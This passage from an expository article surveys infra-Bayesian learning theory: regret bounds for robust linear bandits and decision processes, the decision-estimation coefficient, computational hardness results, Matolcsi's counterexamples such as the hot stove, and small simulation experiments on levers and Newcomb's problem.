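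In a 2024 master's thesis, Kosoy asked whether learning with credal sets can be this fast when the number of actions is very large. The thesis covers a robust version of linear bandits, a standard test case in learning theory. A list z of Z numbers describes each law. For each action, the law allows every distribution over outcomes that satisfies W equations. These equations are linear in z and in the distribution when the other is fixed.

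A law about a conditional probability has this form. Suppose a delivery robot chooses among routes, and the law states that on route a, the probability of being late when it rains is z_a. The equation is

P(late and rain) − z_a P(rain) = 0.

It leaves open how often it rains and how often the robot is late on dry days.

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, follows the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. It keeps the laws that its observations haven't ruled out, finds the one with the highest guaranteed reward, and plays the best action under that law. It repeats the action as long as the average outcome stays close to the credal set that the law assigns to that action. Murphy may choose a different distribution from the set each time, but the set is convex, so the average of Murphy's choices must also lie in it.

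If the average stays close to the set, the learner earns about what the law guarantees. That guarantee is at least as high as any true law's, because the true laws are still among the candidates. If the average moves away from the set, the learner rules out that law and others like it. With the two levers above, an optimistic learner would start with law 2 and pull B. It would stay with B if B yielded 0.7, and would switch to law 1 and lever A if B yielded only 0.5.

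The regret of IUCB is at most of the order

Z² (1/S + 1) R √(WT),

apart from logarithmic factors. The number of actions and the number of outcomes don't appear. S and R describe the geometry of the laws and have no counterpart in classical bandit theory. S is a generalised sine of the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the boundary of the set of all distributions. R resembles a condition number, which measures how strongly a system of equations can magnify small errors in its data.

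A line crossing a disc of radius 1 shows why the angle matters. The segment inside the disc represents the credal set, and the worst case lies at one end of that segment. If the line passes at a distance of 0.5 from the centre, moving it outward by 0.009 shortens each half of the segment by about 0.005. If it passes at a distance of 0.99, the same move shortens each half by about 0.096, roughly 18 times as much. When the line is nearly tangent to the disc, a tiny error about the law therefore causes a large error about the worst case.

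*Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), a post about the thesis, describes this dependence on geometry as one of the thesis's surprising results. Another is that credal sets defined only by linear equations are easier to learn than other convex sets. An interval such as 0.3 to 0.7 for the chance of a payment needs inequalities, so it isn't one of these easier sets. Sets defined by conditional probabilities, as in the rain example, have favourable values of S and R.

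No algorithm can improve on √T regret in general, because linear robust bandits include ordinary linear bandits as a special case. If the outcome is the reward itself and the law fixes only its average for each action, Murphy can always choose the distribution that an ordinary bandit would have used. The learner then sees what it would see in the ordinary problem, for which the √T lower bound is well known. The thesis also uses lower bounds for special cases to examine how regret must depend on the dimension and on S and R.

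Kosoy regards the thesis as a test, using a toy model, of whether learning with credal sets needs an unmanageable amount of data. In this model it doesn't. Kosoy leaves open whether algorithms for linear laws will be part of a finished theory of learning.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

Appel and Kosoy looked for a method that works for any class of infra-bandit laws. They adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had used to measure how hard it is to learn good decisions from ordinary hypotheses. The learner has a forecast F, which gives a distribution over outcomes for each action, and it chooses a probability p for each action. Its choice is poor if some law guarantees much more reward than the learner expects to get, but matches the forecast so closely on the actions the learner is likely to take that experience wouldn't reveal the difference.

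To measure agreement, Appel and Kosoy use the Hellinger distance between two distributions, whose square is

D²(P, Q) = 1 − Σ √(P(o) Q(o)),

with the sum running over all outcomes o. The distance from a forecast to a credal set is the distance to the nearest member of the set. It is zero when the forecast lies inside the set, since Murphy could then have produced exactly what the learner predicts. The coefficient for a forecast F is

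dec_ε(F) = min over p, max over w of E[v*_Λ − v_F(a)], subject to E[D²(F(a), Λ(a))] ≤ ε².

Here v*_Λ is the reward that law Λ guarantees, and v_F(a) is the reward that the forecast predicts for action a. The agent chooses its action with probabilities p, and w assigns weights to the laws. These weights can add up to less than 1, so the limit ε² on squared distance isn't a sharp cut-off. A law at squared distance 2ε² can still have weight 1/2, and half of its shortfall then counts.

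Suppose the forecast gives each of two levers a 1/2 chance of paying 1. Each law in the class sets a minimum for one lever's chance and leaves the other's unconstrained. If the minimum is 0.6, the squared distance between the forecast and the law is about 0.005 for that lever and 0 for the other. A learner that pulls each lever half the time faces an average squared distance of about 0.0025, so ε = 0.05. The law guarantees 0.6 and the learner expects 0.5, a shortfall of 0.1. The shortfall that can go undetected scales with ε, so the coefficient is about 2ε. With K levers, the learner can test each only 1/K of the time, and the coefficient rises to about √(2K) ε.

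The learning algorithm is called E2D, short for "Estimations to Decisions". In each round it does the following:

1. It gets a forecast for every action from a separate estimator.
2. It drops every law whose total squared distance from the forecasts so far exceeds a bound β.
3. It chooses the action probabilities that achieve the minimum in the coefficient, counting only the remaining laws.
4. It draws an action from these probabilities and passes the outcome to the estimator.

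Let dec_ε be the largest value of the coefficient over all forecasts. Appel and Kosoy's Theorem 1 states that if ε = √(β/T), then for every law in the class

Reg_T ≤ 2T dec_ε + α + 2Tδ.

The estimator must satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ. The total squared distance between its forecasts and any true law must be at most β, and its forecasts can overestimate the learner's reward by at most α in total.

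### A forecaster that includes a pessimist

In classical theory the second condition follows from the first, because an accurate forecast of the outcomes is also an accurate forecast of the reward. It need not follow with credal sets. Suppose that under a true law an action's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is always 0.8, and the estimator keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast lies inside the credal set, so its distance from the law is zero. But it is 0.1 too high in every round, and the learner may keep choosing the action because of this overestimate.

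Appel and Kosoy's estimator is a betting market like the one in Kosoy's 2017 forecaster, with a bettor for each law. It adds a pessimist, who always bets that the reward will be lower than forecast. The estimator sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens, and no bettor can own more than this total.

The pessimist's wealth changes in each round by the factor

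1 + √(ln 2 / T) × (forecast reward − actual reward).

In a run of 1,000 rounds, the pessimist's wealth grows by about 0.26% each round that the forecast is 0.9 for an action that pays 0.8. The pessimist starts with about half of all the money and would own all of it after about 264 such rounds, so the forecast has to come down before then.

For a class of N laws, this estimator achieves

β ≤ ln(2N/δ) and α ≤ √T (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

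Take the two levers again, with 500 possible minimums for each, so that N = 1,000. Let T be a million and δ be 0.001. Then β is about 14.5, and with a coefficient of about 2ε the three terms of Theorem 1 come to roughly 15,200, 5,400 and 2,000. The regret is at most about 0.023 a round. With a million laws instead of a thousand, it is at most about 0.026. A large class costs little in regret, because its size enters only through a logarithm. (Exp3 would do at least as well on two levers. The value of the theorem is that it also covers problems where counting actions is useless.)

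For an infinite class, Appel and Kosoy first choose finitely many laws so that every law in the class is close to one of them, then slightly enlarge the credal sets of the chosen laws. Whichever law is true, the enlarged sets of a nearby chosen law then contain all of the environment's behaviour. A classical hypothesis can't be enlarged this way, because it would no longer be a single distribution.

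### Two improved rates, and a gap

For robust linear bandits, the general method lowers the regret bound to the order of

Z (1/S + 1) R √(WT).

The dependence on the dimension falls from Z² to Z, which is also how regret depends on the dimension in classical linear bandits.

The second improvement concerns robust decision processes, in which the learner goes through T episodes of H steps each, in a world with S states (S no longer denotes a sine) and A actions. At each step, the state and the action determine a credal set for the next state and the reward. To apply the general method, Appel and Kosoy treat each episode as one round and the policy for that episode as one action. Tian and colleagues had obtained a regret of order H² (SA)^(1/3) T^(2/3) for an equivalent problem about games against an unknown opponent. Appel and Kosoy reduce this to H √(S³AT).

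Their proof replaces each law by a much vaguer one. At every step and state, the vaguer law has one recommended action and puts a single constraint on its outcome: the expected value of the reward plus a number attached to the next state is at least some constant. One can read the number as the reward guaranteed from the next state onwards, and the constant as the reward guaranteed from the current state. All other actions are unconstrained. The vaguer law is true whenever the original is, and low regret on it implies low regret on the original. The learner can therefore earn what the original law guarantees without working out the rest of what that law implies.

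The improvement from T^(2/3) to √T shows only in very long runs, because the new bound depends more heavily on the number of states. One factor of H in the older bound comes from a different scale for rewards. If we remove that factor and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions.

The general theory also leaves a gap between what E2D achieves and what Appel and Kosoy can prove is unavoidable. The table omits logarithmic factors and the estimator's errors.

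| The coefficient shrinks like | Regret is at most of order | Some law forces regret of order |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | (theorem doesn't apply) |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

These bounds are much further apart than Foster and colleagues' bounds for ordinary hypotheses, but they still determine which classes a learner can learn at a reasonable speed. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and an estimator with small enough errors exists, one algorithm keeps the regret on all laws in the class below a fixed power of T with exponent less than 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can do this. Learnability in this sense is stricter than the kind defined earlier, which sets no rate and lets the regret vanish much later for some laws than for others.

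### Learning the law itself

A learner with low maximin regret may never find out what the true law is. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) studied a task in which the learner must match the law. The task has no rewards or probabilities. In each round the learner sees a situation and names a set of outcomes it considers possible. An unknown true hypothesis from a given class also assigns a set of outcomes to each situation, and the actual outcome always belongs to that set. The learner's answer is correct if it includes the actual outcome and nothing that the true hypothesis excludes. For example, a learner that predicts a car's motion should allow for the driver accelerating or braking, but not for accelerations beyond what the engine can produce.

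Kosoy proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes in N rounds either stays below a constant, grows like √N, or grows like N, depending on the class.

Some hypothesis classes are much harder to learn here than classes of the same size in which each hypothesis predicts a single outcome. Suppose there are 1,000 questions with answers 0 or 1. One unknown question, the special one, must have the answer 1, and each of the others can have either answer. If the learner claims that a question must have the answer 1 and a 0 appears, it has made a mistake and learned only that this question isn't the special one. If it always allows both answers, it is wrong every time the special question comes up, and it can't notice, because the answer 1 fits its prediction. In the worst case the best deterministic learner makes 999 mistakes. It would make at most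 9 with 1,000 hypotheses that each give a single answer to every question. A learner judged by maximin regret avoids this difficulty, because it doesn't need to learn constraints that don't affect the reward it can guarantee.

### How much computation learning takes

These rates count rounds, not computing time. In every round, E2D has to solve a difficult optimisation problem over all laws and action probabilities, and Appel and Kosoy don't address how to do this efficiently. For robust decision processes, no one yet knows whether any algorithm can achieve √T regret in time polynomial in H, S, A and T. Such an algorithm exists for games in which the learner can see its opponent's moves. But Murphy stands for whatever the law leaves open, so the learner sees only the outcome, not the distribution Murphy chose.

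In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first efficient algorithm for a version of robust linear bandits, with regret of order √T. In their version, actions and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear in both, and a law is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. The equations must avoid the near-tangent position described above.

Their learner begins as if Murphy had almost no options, and adds options as Murphy reveals them. It represents the combinations of action and average outcome it considers possible as an ellipsoid, and plays the action with the best worst case among these. In a simpler version of the algorithm, it repeats the action for a block of n rounds. If the block's average outcome lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement multiplies the volume by at least a constant factor,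 so the number of enlargements grows only like log n. The learner can lose up to about n in a block with an enlargement, and loses about √n in any other block, because the random noise in a block's average is about 1/√n. With n = T^(2/3), the total loss over T rounds is of order T^(2/3).

The faster version checks the average after every round and ends the block as soon as the evidence against its current picture is strong enough, so a large surprise ends it early. This reduces the regret to √T. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, found the improvement after Kosoy and Pathak gave it their notes.

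To find the action with the best worst case, the learner has to solve a minimisation over outcomes inside a maximisation over actions. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite the inner minimisation as a maximisation, which leaves a single maximisation problem with nine quadratic constraints, whatever the dimension. An existing algorithm solves problems with a fixed number of such constraints in polynomial time.

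Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. The problem is NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle) instead of a ball, if the actions form a general polytope, or if the equations that define the laws become slightly more complex. The simplex is especially important because the probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes form one. In all three cases, finding the best action is NP-hard even for an agent that knows the true law. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a class in which finding the best action under a known law is easy but learning is still computationally hard. Whether their methods can make Appel and Kosoy's more general algorithm efficient is an open question.

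## Testing whether the guarantees hold outside the hypothesis class

Every learning theorem in the previous section assumes that some law in the class is true of the environment. This is still a realizability assumption, but Appel and Kosoy consider it much weaker and more realistic than the classical one, because a law can leave open whatever the agent can't describe. In one of their examples, fixed probability distributions describe a household robot's movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but no single distribution describes the people around it, who may also change their behaviour in response to the robot. A law can specify the distributions for the objects and leave the people largely unconstrained.

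Kosoy and Pathak mention a case in which the classical assumption, that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, can't hold for everyone. Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each wants low regret against every strategy in some class. A strategy that achieves this may fall outside the class, and if both players use one that does, each faces an opponent the class doesn't include. Even then, a law that describes only part of Bob's behavior can be true.

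Other ways of relaxing realizability have different drawbacks. An agnostic guarantee compares the learner with the best strategy in a given class, whatever the environment. According to Kosoy and Pathak, achieving such a guarantee usually takes too much data in reinforcement learning, as the combination lock illustrated. Another approach accepts hypotheses that are only approximately true and adds to the regret bound a term that grows with their distance from the truth. Appel and Kosoy object that the approximation typically has to be good in every state, while realistic approximations are often inaccurate outside particular regions.

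An infra-Bayesian agent can ensure that its hypothesis class contains a true law by including the law that allows anything to happen, which is true of every environment. But this law guarantees only what the agent can secure through its actions alone. If the agent has two levers that may each give no reward, the guarantee is zero, and every policy has zero regret. The agent also can't include every more informative law. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* cites no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that a learner must start with fewer hypotheses than there are possibilities.

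One could build a class by listing full descriptions that are too complex to compute with, then replacing each with a simpler law that it satisfies. If the truth was on the original list, the new list includes a true law, but the simplification may have removed all the useful information. The theorems therefore protect the agent only as far as some true law in its class guarantees enough reward to rule out bad behaviour.

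### Why Murphy avoids the alternating sequence

In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi gave infra-Bayesian learners versions of the problems that defeat classical learners. The first problem concerns the flawed policy that plays the bad action, worth 0, until the observations stop alternating, and then plays the good action, worth 1.

Low regret on the law that allows anything is enough to rule out this flaw. Under that law, an agent that always plays the good action is guaranteed 1 a turn. Against the flawed policy, Murphy would produce the alternating sequence and limit the agent to 0 a turn. The flawed policy therefore has a regret of 1 a turn on this law.

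Matolcsi's test for infra-Bayesian learners is harder because the observations also affect the reward. The agent gets a bonus of 10 each time it observes a 0, and no bonus for a 1. (Dividing all rewards by 11 would put them back between 0 and 1.) Suppose each law in the class constrains every turn separately, by requiring the chance of a 1 to lie between a and b whichever action the agent takes. Murphy can hurt the agent by withholding bonuses or by triggering the flaw, but to trigger the flaw he has to show a 0 every other turn. The table shows his options under the law that allows anything.

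| What Murphy shows | What the flawed policy does | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | Plays the good action from the second turn | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, … | Plays the bad action forever | 5 |

Murphy shows only 1s. No policy can guarantee more than 1 a turn, so the flawed policy has almost no regret. The other laws don't rule out the flaw either. If b is at most 0.99, each new pair of observations continues the pattern with probability at most 0.99. The agent then makes at most about 200 bad plays on average, which is negligible over a long horizon. If b is above 0.99, Murphy can show 1s almost all the time and hold the agent to at most 1.1 a turn, so he still has no reason to alternate.

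A real environment isn't selected to minimise the agent's reward, so it may well produce the alternating sequence. The flawed policy then earns 5 a turn, while the good action would raise that to 6. The guarantee still holds because its lower bound is only 1.

A guarantee of this kind can permit frequent mistakes. Suppose the environment gives the agent u more reward per turn than a law's worst case, whatever the agent does, and a certain mistake reduces its reward by c. An agent that makes the mistake on a share s of its turns receives, on average, u − sc more per turn than the law guarantees. Low regret requires only that this difference isn't negative, so it permits any s up to u/c. Here u is 5 and c is 1, so the agent may make the mistake on every turn.

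### A law that covers part of the pattern

Finite-state hypotheses remove the flaw on the alternating sequence, as in the classical case. Matolcsi then considers a policy with the same flaw on the square-free sequence, which has a 0 at every position divisible by a square larger than 1.

No finite-state law determines the whole sequence, but a simple one determines a third of it. This law requires every fourth bit and every ninth bit to be 0 and lets Murphy choose the rest, which make up 3/4 × 8/9 = 2/3 of the sequence. If the agent always plays the good action, Murphy's best choice is to make all of those bits 1. The agent then gets a bonus on a third of its turns, and its guaranteed average is 10/3 + 1, or about 4.33.

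The square-free sequence has slightly fewer 1s, at 6/π², or about 0.608, of the positions. To produce it, Murphy must give the agent an extra 10 × (0.667 − 0.608) ≈ 0.59 a turn in bonuses. But he gains 1 a turn against the flawed policy, because it plays the bad action. The policy therefore earns only about 3.92 a turn, which is 0.41 below the guarantee. A learner with low regret on this law can't have the flaw, but one with low regret on every ordinary finite-state environment still could.

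The protection is only partial, because when u = 0.59 and c = 1, a less extreme policy could still play the bad action on up to 59% of its turns. Laws that cover more squares lower this limit.

| Multiples that must be 0 | Share of positions left to Murphy | Guaranteed average | Bad action permitted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.750 | 3.50 | every turn |
| 4 and 9 | 0.667 | 4.33 | 59% of turns |
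| 4, 9 and 25 | 0.640 | 4.60 | 32% of turns |
| 4, 9, 25 and 49 | 0.627 | 4.73 | 19% of turns |

A learner with low regret on all such laws must eventually play the good action almost always. But the laws quickly become large. The law in the last row needs a clock with 44,100 states to keep count of the positions, compared with 36 for the law about 4 and 9.

How detailed the law must be also depends on the other payoffs. If the bonus were 100 instead of 10, Murphy would have to give up 5.9 a turn to produce the square-free sequence, and the law about 4 and 9 would offer no protection. A law would not limit the bad action at all unless it covered the squares of all primes up to 17.

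Matolcsi sees this kind of partial description as the main hope of infra-Bayesian learning. The class of laws might be small enough for the agent to store and still contain a close enough approximation to every environment the agent can expect to meet. Whether such a class exists is an open question, and Matolcsi isn't sure what "every environment we can expect" would mean.

### The Morse code again

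These tests apply to any policy with low regret. A policy that is optimal for a prior over laws is more likely to behave sensibly, but Matolcsi shows that it can still play the bad action in response to the Morse code messages that falsely promise bonuses for doing so.

The deception again needs a contrived prior. Suppose the prior gives fairly large weight to laws that require Murphy to make such an offer and keep it, and very little to any other law that requires Morse code. Under a law that leaves Murphy free, he would rather show only 1s than send the message. If about half of the message's bits are 0s, he gives away 5 a turn while he sends it, and the agent loses only 1 by complying. The guarantee under that law is therefore the same whether or not the agent would comply, so the laws that require the bonuses determine whether it complies. As with the Bayesian agent, a broken promise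 doesn't refute the law that requires Murphy to make and keep the next offer.

A prior that favours simple laws, as in Solomonoff induction, might prevent this. It might also protect an ordinary Bayesian, and Matolcsi considers the two problems very similar. The square-free example gives slightly more hope for the infra-Bayesian agent, because a law that describes part of what is happening can make the deception worthwhile for Murphy, so a learner with low regret on that law must be prepared for it.

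### The hot stove

Matolcsi describes an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns and assumes Murphy controls everything else. When it rains and the agent stubs its toe, it expects this of Murphy and stays away from the stove. When the rain stops, it suspects that Murphy is trying to lure it into touching the stove, and it still stays away. Then it finds a coin. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more to the agent than avoiding a burn, so Murphy wouldn't have allowed both just to get it burned. The agent has no plan for such good luck, so it might touch the stove.

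Suppose the agent gets 1 each turn for leaving the stove alone and 0 for touching it, plus any reward from the rest of the world, which is 0 at worst. The law guarantees 1 a turn. If the rest of the world adds 0.3 a turn, an agent with low regret can touch the stove on at most 30% of its turns. If the rest of the world adds 1 or more, the agent can touch the stove on every turn and still earn at least the guaranteed amount, even though the evidence that the stove burns is equally strong in both cases.

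Good luck refutes only the expectation that Murphy will do all the harm he can, not the law about the stove. The guarantee rests on that expectation. Good luck never occurs in the worst case, so the guarantee doesn't constrain what the agent does when luck does occur.

Matolcsi admits that the story is somewhat unfair. The agent is safe if another law in its class accounts for most of its good luck, as the law about every fourth and ninth bit accounted for most of the bonuses. It can then treat the small remainder as a lure. But it is unclear which laws could account for every kind of good luck closely enough.

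### Guaranteeing an average for everything else

The best repair Matolcsi had heard of would add laws designed for this purpose. Under each law, the stove always burns and everything else brings an average of at least r a turn, and the class includes laws with many different values of r. If the rest of the world brings 3 a turn and some law sets r at 2.9, the unexplained part falls from 3 to 0.1. The agent may then touch the stove on at most 10% of its turns.

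Each law must specify a period to average over. The period could be fixed, as in a law that requires at least 35 good observations in every 100 turns. But good and bad observations may come in longer and longer runs, as in the coin sequence from the first section, whose runs double in length. If heads are good, some run of tails will eventually be longer than any given period, so every law of this kind is false. Yet at least a third of the observations so far are always good. If each is worth 3, the agent averages at least 1 a turn that no true law in the class accounts for, and the guarantee doesn't limit how often it touches the stove.

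The other option is to average over the agent's whole life, using its discount factor γ. But the definition of learnability holds each law fixed while γ approaches 1, and a law that depends on γ would change with the agent's horizon. Matolcsi gives the example of a law under which the stove burns the agent at most 1/(2(1 − γ)) times and then turns things to gold. An agent with a horizon of 1,000 turns would need 500 burns to test this law, and one with a horizon of a million would need 500,000.

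In both cases the test takes up about 39% of the discounted value of the agent's life. If the law is false, the agent suffers burns throughout that time. If the law is true and the agent doesn't test it, the agent misses the gold it could have had for the other 61%. A longer horizon doesn't help, so a class with such laws isn't learnable. If the law instead set the limit at 10,000 burns, the agent with a horizon of a million turns could test it in about 1% of its life.

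Matolcsi sees no third way to define the average. The idea may be useful later, but it doesn't solve the problem as it stands.

### Exploration or a gap in the guarantee

Kosoy replied in the comments on Matolcsi's post that the agent touches the stove because it is exploring. A learner has to investigate hypotheses under which touching the stove is sometimes good, and Kosoy argued that the example was chosen to make exploration look like a mistake. Kosoy compared the agent to scientists who played with chemicals, who may also have looked foolish but whose work led to fertilisers, medicines and plastics.

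Matolcsi answered that this agent has already seen the stove burn its hand many times. All learners must explore, but it is odd that a change in the weather can remove the guarantee that the agent will avoid a stove it knows to be hot. The limit u/c supports Matolcsi. The learners in the previous section explore on a vanishing share of turns, whereas this agent can have low regret even if it touches the stove on every turn.

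Kosoy accepted that the regret bound doesn't exclude this behaviour, but argued that natural algorithms wouldn't show it. An optimistic learner such as IUCB follows the best policy for a plausible law, so it has no reason to touch the stove unless some plausible law makes that worthwhile. On Matolcsi's alternating sequence, the learner that plays the action with the best average so far settles on the good action if it chooses its test turns at random, because the good action then averages about 6 and the bad one about 5. Matolcsi's examples therefore show a gap in what the theorems prove, but not that a typical infra-Bayesian algorithm would fail.

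Kosoy's argument assumes that the best policy for a law is a reasonable one, but a law can have several best policies. Suppose that a good observation is worth 1, a bad one is worth 0, and the agent has two actions, one of which reduces its reward by 0.1. If the law allows anything to happen, always taking the other action is optimal. Taking the penalized action after each good observation is also optimal, because in the worst case no good observation ever comes.

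To exclude such policies, Kosoy considered requiring robustly optimal ones, which are the limits of optimal policies as the noise added to the law goes to zero. With noise, a good observation sometimes comes by accident, and giving up 0.1 after it is a waste. A learner would have to converge to the robustly optimal policy for the true law. But Kosoy soon noticed that this requirement makes no sense when several laws are true, because in general no single policy is optimal for all of them.

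A weaker version would let the learner converge to a robustly optimal policy for some more specific version of a true law. This would allow the wasteful policy again, because under one of these more specific laws, the wasteful action causes the next observation to be good. The agent could instead use a law under which its actions don't affect the observations. Kosoy guessed that the requirement would then be consistent if the agent could make random choices that Murphy can't observe. But such choices would undermine the framework's treatment of Newcomb's problem, at least in its present form.

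Kosoy tentatively concluded that the agent may have to touch the stove sometimes, because it can never fully learn that the stove always burns. If its prior is rich enough, touching the stove might always have some benefit elsewhere that the agent hasn't discovered. An agent with a perfect model of its environment wouldn't need to check, but it would also have no unexpected benefits to find.

Kosoy and Matolcsi also disagree about whether an agent could have a rich enough class of laws. Kosoy finds it natural to assume that some prior is both rich and computationally feasible. A computationally bounded version of Solomonoff's prior almost qualifies, but fails roughly because P is not equal to NP, as most computer scientists believe. Kosoy also points to deep learning, in which simple algorithms acquire abilities across many domains, and expects the mathematical explanation to involve such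 a prior. An agent might consider still more hypotheses by representing them symbolically, as people seem to do. The success of deep learning is evidence that a feasible learner can find many regularities in the real world, but weaker evidence that those regularities would guarantee enough reward to keep u small.

Matolcsi considers the guarantees that anyone can currently prove for infra-Bayesian agents in general environments "pretty weak". An agent probably needs a very broad class of very detailed laws to avoid confusion when good things happen, and Matolcsi has no clear idea how much of the world those laws would have to cover. The next step would be to find a class that is detailed enough but still fits inside an agent smaller than its environment, though Matolcsi doubts that theory can settle what is realistic. Matolcsi still considers the framework at least some improvement on classical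 learning theory.

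## Running an infra-Bayesian agent on a computer

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published the first working program that stores infra-Bayesian beliefs, updates them and acts on them. It handles very small problems with finitely many outcomes. The problems are stateless, meaning the agent's actions never change the situation it faces next turn.

### Storing a belief as a few corner points

An infradistribution usually contains infinitely many a-measures, so a program can't list them all. But the agent only needs the smallest value among them. The value of an a-measure, λE_μ[f] + b, changes linearly across the set, and a linear quantity on a set with corners reaches its minimum at a corner. For a lever that gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the program stores only 0.3 and 0.7. For two such levers, it stores four points, one for each combination of endpoints.

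The raw update is linear too, so it maps straight lines to straight lines and creates no new corners. The program can therefore update the stored points one at a time and then renormalise.

Each point contains a probability distribution over whole histories, which the program also has to compress. If a lever has a fixed chance of paying, the order of past payments doesn't matter. The program then needs only the number of pulls N and the number of payments R. After 100 pulls there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences but only 101 possible values of R. When a distribution mixes several payment probabilities p_i with weights c_i, a particular sequence has the probability

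Σ c_i p_i^R (1 − p_i)^(N − R),

and predicting the next payment from these terms reproduces Bayes' rule.

The agent chooses from a finite grid of policies, some of them random. With two levers, the grid might contain every probability of pulling the first lever from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. On each turn the agent does the following:

1. It computes the lower expectation of every policy on the grid, which is the smallest value over the stored points.
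2. It selects the policy with the highest lower expectation and draws an action from it.
3. It observes the result and updates its stored points.

The program passes the policy to the environment along with the action, so a simulated predictor can respond to it.

### Two experiments with levers

The first experiment checked whether the program reproduces ordinary Bayesian behaviour when it should. Aryal and colleagues gave an infra-Bayesian agent a single a-measure, with the same grid of hypotheses and uniform prior as an ordinary Bayesian agent. With one a-measure there is nothing to minimise over, so the two agents should behave identically. They played four versions of a two-lever problem, with different gaps between the levers. When both used the same random seeds, their regret and choices were identical.

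The second experiment used the two levers from the section on credal sets, where the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second lever for a guaranteed average of 0.4. When each agent was simulated in its own worst case, the infra-Bayesian agent lost less than the Bayesian agents. But each of those Bayesian agents was certain of one corner of the allowed region, and a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have matched the infra-Bayesian one. The experiment also doesn't test the objection to averaging that Kosoy raised on AXRP, because none of its Bayesian agents averaged over the set.

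The agent's regret in this experiment can grow by up to 0.3 a turn and never levels off. Aryal and colleagues list this linear growth as a limitation. They measure regret against an agent that knows the true probabilities, whereas the theorems on learning use maximin regret. The agent's maximin regret is zero, because the law guarantees only 0.4 a turn and the agent gets at least that.

### Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor

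In the third experiment, box A contains $1 and box B contains $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. The predictor's accuracy α ranges from 0.5, which is guessing, to 1. A one-boxer finds box B full with probability α and expects 10α. A two-boxer finds it full only when the predictor is wrong, and expects 10(1 − α) + 1. These are equal when

10α = 10(1 − α) + 1,

which gives α = 0.55. One-boxing is better above this accuracy and two-boxing below it. At an accuracy of 0.9, for example, one-boxing brings $9 on average and two-boxing $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent switched at 0.55, as it should.

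The agent had nothing to learn, because the program gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Each policy then leads to one known distribution of outcomes, so the worst-case rule has no effect. The program also doesn't need the Nirvana trick, since it calculates the prediction directly from the policy. The agent succeeds because it compares whole policies, and an updateless Bayesian would do the same. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an evidential agent would one-box here too. They also report optimal play in Death in Damascus and a coordination game, some versions of which require random choices. A more informative test would use an agent that has to learn from its rewards that it faces a predictor.

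### The lever that sometimes loses 1,000

The fourth experiment is the only one in which the infra-Bayesian agent both learns and faces Knightian uncertainty. At the start of each run, one lever is given a 0.7 chance of yielding a reward of 1 and the other a 0.3 chance, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world each pull of the 0.7 lever also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The published results are consistent with runs of 100 turns in which this chance is 1%. Each pull of the dangerous lever then loses 10 on average but earns 0.4 more than the other lever, so it adds 9.6 to the agent's regret.

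The infra-Bayesian agent puts ordinary weights on which lever pays more but takes the union of the safe and risky hypotheses, whereas the Bayesian agents give the risky world a probability. The table shows agents that always choose the action they currently value most. The catastrophe rate is the share of runs with a loss of 1,000.

| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
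|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

In the mostly risky setting, the infra-Bayesian agent works out which lever pays more and then avoids it. Its median regret is 9.6, equal to one pull of the dangerous lever. The Bayesian with the right prior does equally well. The Bayesian with the wrong prior typically keeps pulling the dangerous lever until it loses 1,000, which proves that the world is risky. About 37% of the time, it pulls the lever 100 times without such a loss. These lucky runs have the highest regret, 960, because Aryal and colleagues calculate regret from the expected loss of each pull, not the actual loss.

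With the wrong prior, Bayesian agents that used Thompson sampling did little better. These agents act on a hypothesis drawn at random according to its current probability, and their median regret was 595.2.

In a safe world, the infra-Bayesian agent gives up 0.4 on nearly every turn by being cautious. It never learns that the world is safe, because safe and risky worlds differ only in the lever it avoids. The Bayesian agent's median loss of 0.4 doesn't reflect the rare risky worlds, where it loses about 600. Including them raises its average loss to roughly 7, still far below the infra-Bayesian agent's 39.6.

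Avoiding the higher-reward lever increases reward by 9.6 a turn in a risky world and reduces it by 0.4 in a safe one, so avoiding it is better on average if the chance of a risky world is above 4%. A Bayesian agent that knows which lever gives more reward avoids that lever when its own probability of a risky world is above 4%. The Bayesian in the third row fails because it starts with a probability of 1% when the true chance is 99%, but a prior of 10% would have made it cautious. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need even a rough estimate of this probability, but it does need someone to include the risky world among its hypotheses. Otherwise, it would have pulled the dangerous lever too.

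### Why the program doesn't scale up easily

Aryal and colleagues leave continuous states, large hypothesis classes and the use of neural networks to future work. The grid of policies alone, in steps of 0.1, grows from 11 policies for two levers to 92,378 for ten. If the agent has memory, a policy must specify an action after every sequence of observations. With two actions, two possible observations and ten turns, there are 1,023 such sequences and so 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies.

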